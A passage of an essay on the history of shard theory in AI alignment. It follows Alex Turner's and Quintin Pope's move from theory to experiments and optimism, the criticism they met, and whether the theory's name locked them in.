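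Turner's list did not include "shard", though one commenter proposed adding it, along with "subagent" and "goal". "Shard" partly passes McDermott's test. If we rename the juice-shard G0034, we can still say that juice rewards strengthened certain computations that now affect what the child does. But we lose the suggestion that these computations form a distinct piece that one could pick out from its surroundings, which nobody has established. "Shard" therefore seems to be a mild case of the problem Turner described. His list does include "power-seeking", the subject of two of his earlier papers, so he was not simply sparing his own vocabulary. The current version on his website, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, adds "hallucination" and "reasoning" models but still leaves out "shard".

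### Who already knew

Turner gave his most personal account of the debate in 2024, in reply to Ngo's complaint that shard theory was not a theory. He said he could have written more, but had got stuck and burned out before getting past "the 101-level content". He felt "gaslit" by people who said that everyone already knew this material, or that they had invented it long ago, but who did not seem to him to understand it. He also felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. Theoretical progress had also come to seem less important, since he had not yet confirmed by experiment that real systems develop several situational shards. He had grown sick of the site and decided to get results instead.

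This is good evidence that the criticism hurt, but it is less clear that the name was responsible. The loudest complaints that everyone already knew the idea were about the July 2022 essay on reward, which does not depend on shards. Authors dislike being told their idea is old, whatever they call it. A new name may still have made such complaints more likely, since some readers thought the forum rewarded people for renaming existing work.

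Turner did not take all criticism this way. When a commenter asked whether they were one of the people he meant, he answered that he had basically always enjoyed talking with them, even when they disagreed. He also acknowledged that the 2022 review had shown more appreciation for the shard theory posts than he had noticed at the time. One reader offered to interview him and try writing the introductory material themselves.

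In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner wrote that people became defensive when he pointed out mistakes, and he considered several explanations. He admitted that he was sometimes combative online, which he regretted and was trying to change. He thought people might see him as "an Optimist" whose points they had to fight at any cost, or might simply disagree with him this much, though he doubted the latter. He noticed the same defensiveness towards Matthew Barnett, another critic of common arguments about AI risk, whom he considered consistently dispassionate. If Turner was right about Barnett, neither his own tone nor the name of his theory can fully explain the defensiveness.

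Turner concluded by giving up on communicating with most people who had been in the community for more than about three years. The version on his website leaves out these passages and ends with a call to develop better habits.

### Why the theory posts stopped

In an October 2024 retrospective, Turner wrote that he had worked on shard theory from February to December 2022. He said he moved to experiments because AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference, because he was emotionally tired of arguing on LessWrong, and because the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that arguing online was not very productive. As Turner remembered it, Critch advised him to do something that other people did not know how to do, so that when someone asked how he had done it, he could say, "well, thanks to shard theory…"

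Turner says he came up with steering vectors at this point. On this account, he was still interested in the theory when he stopped writing about it, because the experiments were partly a better way to win the argument. Two of his reasons would apply equally to someone who had never named a theory.

The change left some critics without answers. In a 2023 exchange, Dai asked why Turner spent so much effort on Yudkowsky and MIRI. Dai suggested that if Turner thought he had dealt with their worries, he could turn to other objections, including Dai's own about AI systems built on shard theory. Turner answered that many common beliefs about alignment came from MIRI and *Risks from Learned Optimization*. He thought MIRI's concerns were mostly not worth worrying about, but people around him disagreed, and he expected their beliefs to affect how governments regulate AI. It also bothered him that MIRI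 still attracted money and attention when, in his view, it had released almost no technical work that helped with alignment since about 2016.

Turner answered Dai's own objections by saying that he put little value on further theoretical research, including on shard theory, though he thought shard theory was quite a bit better than other theory. He also had less hope for debate on LessWrong, and had been worn out by arguing there since the previous December. He told Dai that he had enjoyed their exchanges.

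Dai was not satisfied, and pointed out that researchers had worked on controlling GANs, a kind of image generator, before a different design replaced them and probably made much of that work useless. He said the same could happen to experiments on current AI systems. He argued that concentrating on experiments made sense only if Turner had first chosen a good direction. He also thought people should worry that the theory's researchers had not dealt with basic objections to it.

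On AXRP, Pope had touched on the concern about changes in network design. Belrose's group had developed a method for finding which internal patterns in a transformer language model correspond to truth, and it also worked on an LSTM, an older kind of network with a memory. This is encouraging, but an older design is a weaker test than one that nobody has invented yet.

Experiments on the models of 2023 could not have settled Dai's other questions, which were about the utility function that shards might agree on and the pressure of competition. Dai had earlier remarked that none of the main proponents had responded to his question about the long run, perhaps because they had not seen it. Turner then answered it at length, so he was not refusing to engage. But his answer prompted the further worries, and Turner accepted that he had not responded to Dai's concerns in detail.

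The simplest explanation is that Turner had limited time and had moved to Google DeepMind, where he thought he could do more good. Another reader, looking back at the thread, was puzzled that Dai's first question had so many upvotes. This reader thought it was obviously reasonable to focus on MIRI because it was so influential, even if shard theory had other problems.

### From shard theory to AI optimism

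Pope took a different path, for reasons that came from shard theory itself. On AXRP, he compared alignment to copying a painting without knowing which of its features matter. A photograph would reproduce the colours more exactly, but a painted copy might also reproduce the texture and smell of the paint. Pope thinks we are in a similar position with human values, so the best approach is to give an AI its values through the same kind of process that gives people theirs. He thought that current training, with a great deal of prediction followed by some RL, was already close to this.

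He also argued that the process tolerates large changes. Blind people have much the same morals as sighted people, although they learn from very different experience. People who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since shortly after birth behave almost like everyone else, and evolution is unlikely to have adapted the brain to such cases. This is a reason for optimism, but it is hard to reconcile with other parts of shard theory. If values survive such large changes, they seem to depend less on the path of learning than Chan's sixth thesis implies. Turner's diamond plan also relied on that dependence, because it needed early training to have lasting effects.

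Daniel Filan observed that the research projects done under the name did not look like attempts to raise an AI as one would raise a child. Pope's team, for example, wanted to detect how further training changes a language model. Their method would run the old and new versions through many conversations and automatically group similar conversations. If most of the conversations that praised geese came from the new version, the developers would learn that training had made the model more likely to praise geese, which they might never have thought to check.

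Pope agreed that such projects were ordinary alignment work. He said the theory's controversial claim is largely that fairly simple deep learning methods are the right way to give an AI good values. Anyone who accepts this has much the same projects to choose from as other alignment researchers. He also rejected the view that OpenAI's efforts to shape its language models were "fake" alignment research. If Pope was right, the theory left little need for a separate shard theory research programme, which would explain why so little of the later work used its concepts.

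Pope's writing for the forums had already turned to AI risk in general. In March 2023, he responded to an interview with Yudkowsky in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to adopt the "security mindset" used in computer security, where ordinary caution is not enough to keep a system safe. Pope replied that most fields do without it, including child-rearing, which he considered an important analogue to training an AI. He also argued that a system in training does not face adversaries to the same extent as a computer network. Users may later try to get round a model's safety training, he wrote, but the model is not trying to help them. Later in 2023, Pope and Belrose began publishing together under the name "AI Optimism".

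The comparison with raising children relies on the premise that people and AI systems learn in similar ways, so Pope kept a central part of shard theory while using its name less. This counts against the idea that he was attached to the name, though he may have been attached to the theory's hopeful conclusions.

He argued on AXRP that alignment is ahead of capabilities, because nobody knows the first twenty proteins one would need to build molecular machines, but everybody knows that such machines should take apart zero people. However, the example only shows that the right answer is easy to know. Critics such as Soares worry that a system could know it and still not act on it.

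### A team with its own shirts

In October 2026, MATS was still describing Team Shard as its "shard theory stream". Turner and Cloud sell Team Shard shirts nearly at cost on a website called shardtheory.clothing, but only members can get a coloured one. Former members' testimonials praise the mentoring and the confidence they gained, but none mentions shard theory.

The name had referred to a team as well as a theory almost from the beginning, which could explain why it was kept. A mentoring group needs a name that applicants recognize, and by 2024 this one was associated with steering vectors and several successful careers. No one has publicly said that belonging to the team affected their judgement of the theory. The name may have affected outsiders more subtly. MATS credits shard theory with helping to produce steering vectors, much as Critch had suggested Turner might, and an applicant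 could easily think that the method's success supports the theory more than it does.

### Was this lock-in?

Economists speak of lock-in when an early choice, such as the QWERTY keyboard layout, becomes hard to abandon because many people have built on it. Researchers who publicly tie themselves to a named theory might also find it hard to abandon. If this happened to Turner and Pope, we would expect them to have retracted nothing, kept working on the theory, and treated every result as support for it.

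Proponents did retract some of their claims. Pope gave up his view that shards would make every beneficial trade. Turner downgraded part of the maze evidence within weeks, and in 2025 he withdrew an argument about reward. In his October 2024 retrospective, he wished he had said "shard frame" instead of "shard theory" and had laid out his claims as a series of propositions, which would have made them easier to criticize and his own mistakes easier to notice.

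Turner was harsher about his earlier work. NeurIPS had accepted two of his papers on mathematical conditions under which decision-makers tend to seek power. He remained proud of the mathematics but thought the papers wrongly treated reward as the agent's goal, and he sometimes fantasized about retracting the first so that it would stop misleading people. This shows that he can turn against a public position he has taken, and also how firmly he holds the argument about reward, which was his reason for doing so.

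None of these retractions concerned shard theory's core claims. In 2024, Turner still thought the theory "broadly correct", and in December 2025 he abandoned a draft concession and defended the essay on reward. Either attachment to the idea or good reasons to believe it could explain this. Some of the core claims had held up reasonably well by then, including that a trained network can have several goals that depend on context.

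The prediction of continued investment fails more clearly. Turner spent eleven months on the theory, compared with about four years on ways to stop an AI from causing drastic side effects. He then worked on steering vectors, and later on training models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt, such as a user's mistaken opinion. He still hopes to supervise someone who will formalize shard theory, but has not made this his own main work. He seems to change topics every few years, whether or not he has a name to defend.

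On AXRP, Pope counted as successes for shard theory the similarity between the brain and current deep learning systems, and the way a language model's apparent values change with context. He admitted that most of the theory's successes were explanations of things people already knew. He also predicted that developers would not end up with systems that pursue roughly the same thing in every context, because such systems would be useless. His example of such a system was a language model that researchers had trained too hard to write positive text. It steered conversations towards a wedding party, and when it could not, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party.

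Filan pointed out that steering every conversation to weddings requires flexibility. An AI could likewise adapt to each situation while pursuing a single long-term goal, and it might be very useful until that goal caused trouble. Pope's prediction is therefore harder to check than it sounds.

In 2024, Turner also acknowledged that the theory suits chatbots less naturally than agents, because it is harder to say what the shards would be in a model like Gemini Pro than in a person or a maze-solving network. He still considered it a productive way to think about language models.

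On 1 April 2023, Turner even joked about seeing confirmation everywhere. His post *Definitive confirmation of shard theory* announced that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open language model, had exactly 46 shards. Programmers split large models into files that they also call shards, and he had noticed these while downloading the model. He declared the theory correct, at least for this model, and said he was embarrassed to have argued for months instead of checking. GPT-4 helped him identify some of the shards, including an "Argumentative Shard" that disputes every statement. One reader pointed out that human DNA also comes in 46 pieces, and took this as evidence that human values would be easy to reach. The joke shows that Turner knew a committed theorist can mistake anything for proof, but not that he avoided this himself.

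The name is the clearest case of lock-in. Anthis proposed a different label in November 2022, and Turner partly agreed with his reasons at the time and regretted the name again in 2024. By then a wiki page, a sequence of posts, a MATS stream and a line of clothing all used the name, as did Turner's critics. Turner could have switched to another name, but readers would still have needed the old one to find the work.

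The nearest comparison is Byrnes, who shares much of the theory's picture of the brain but did not adopt its name. He was still publishing long posts on human behaviour in 2025, well after Turner had largely stopped writing theory. The name may have made the debate more tiring for Turner, but Byrnes also made milder claims about genes and reward, so critics may have had less to dispute with him.
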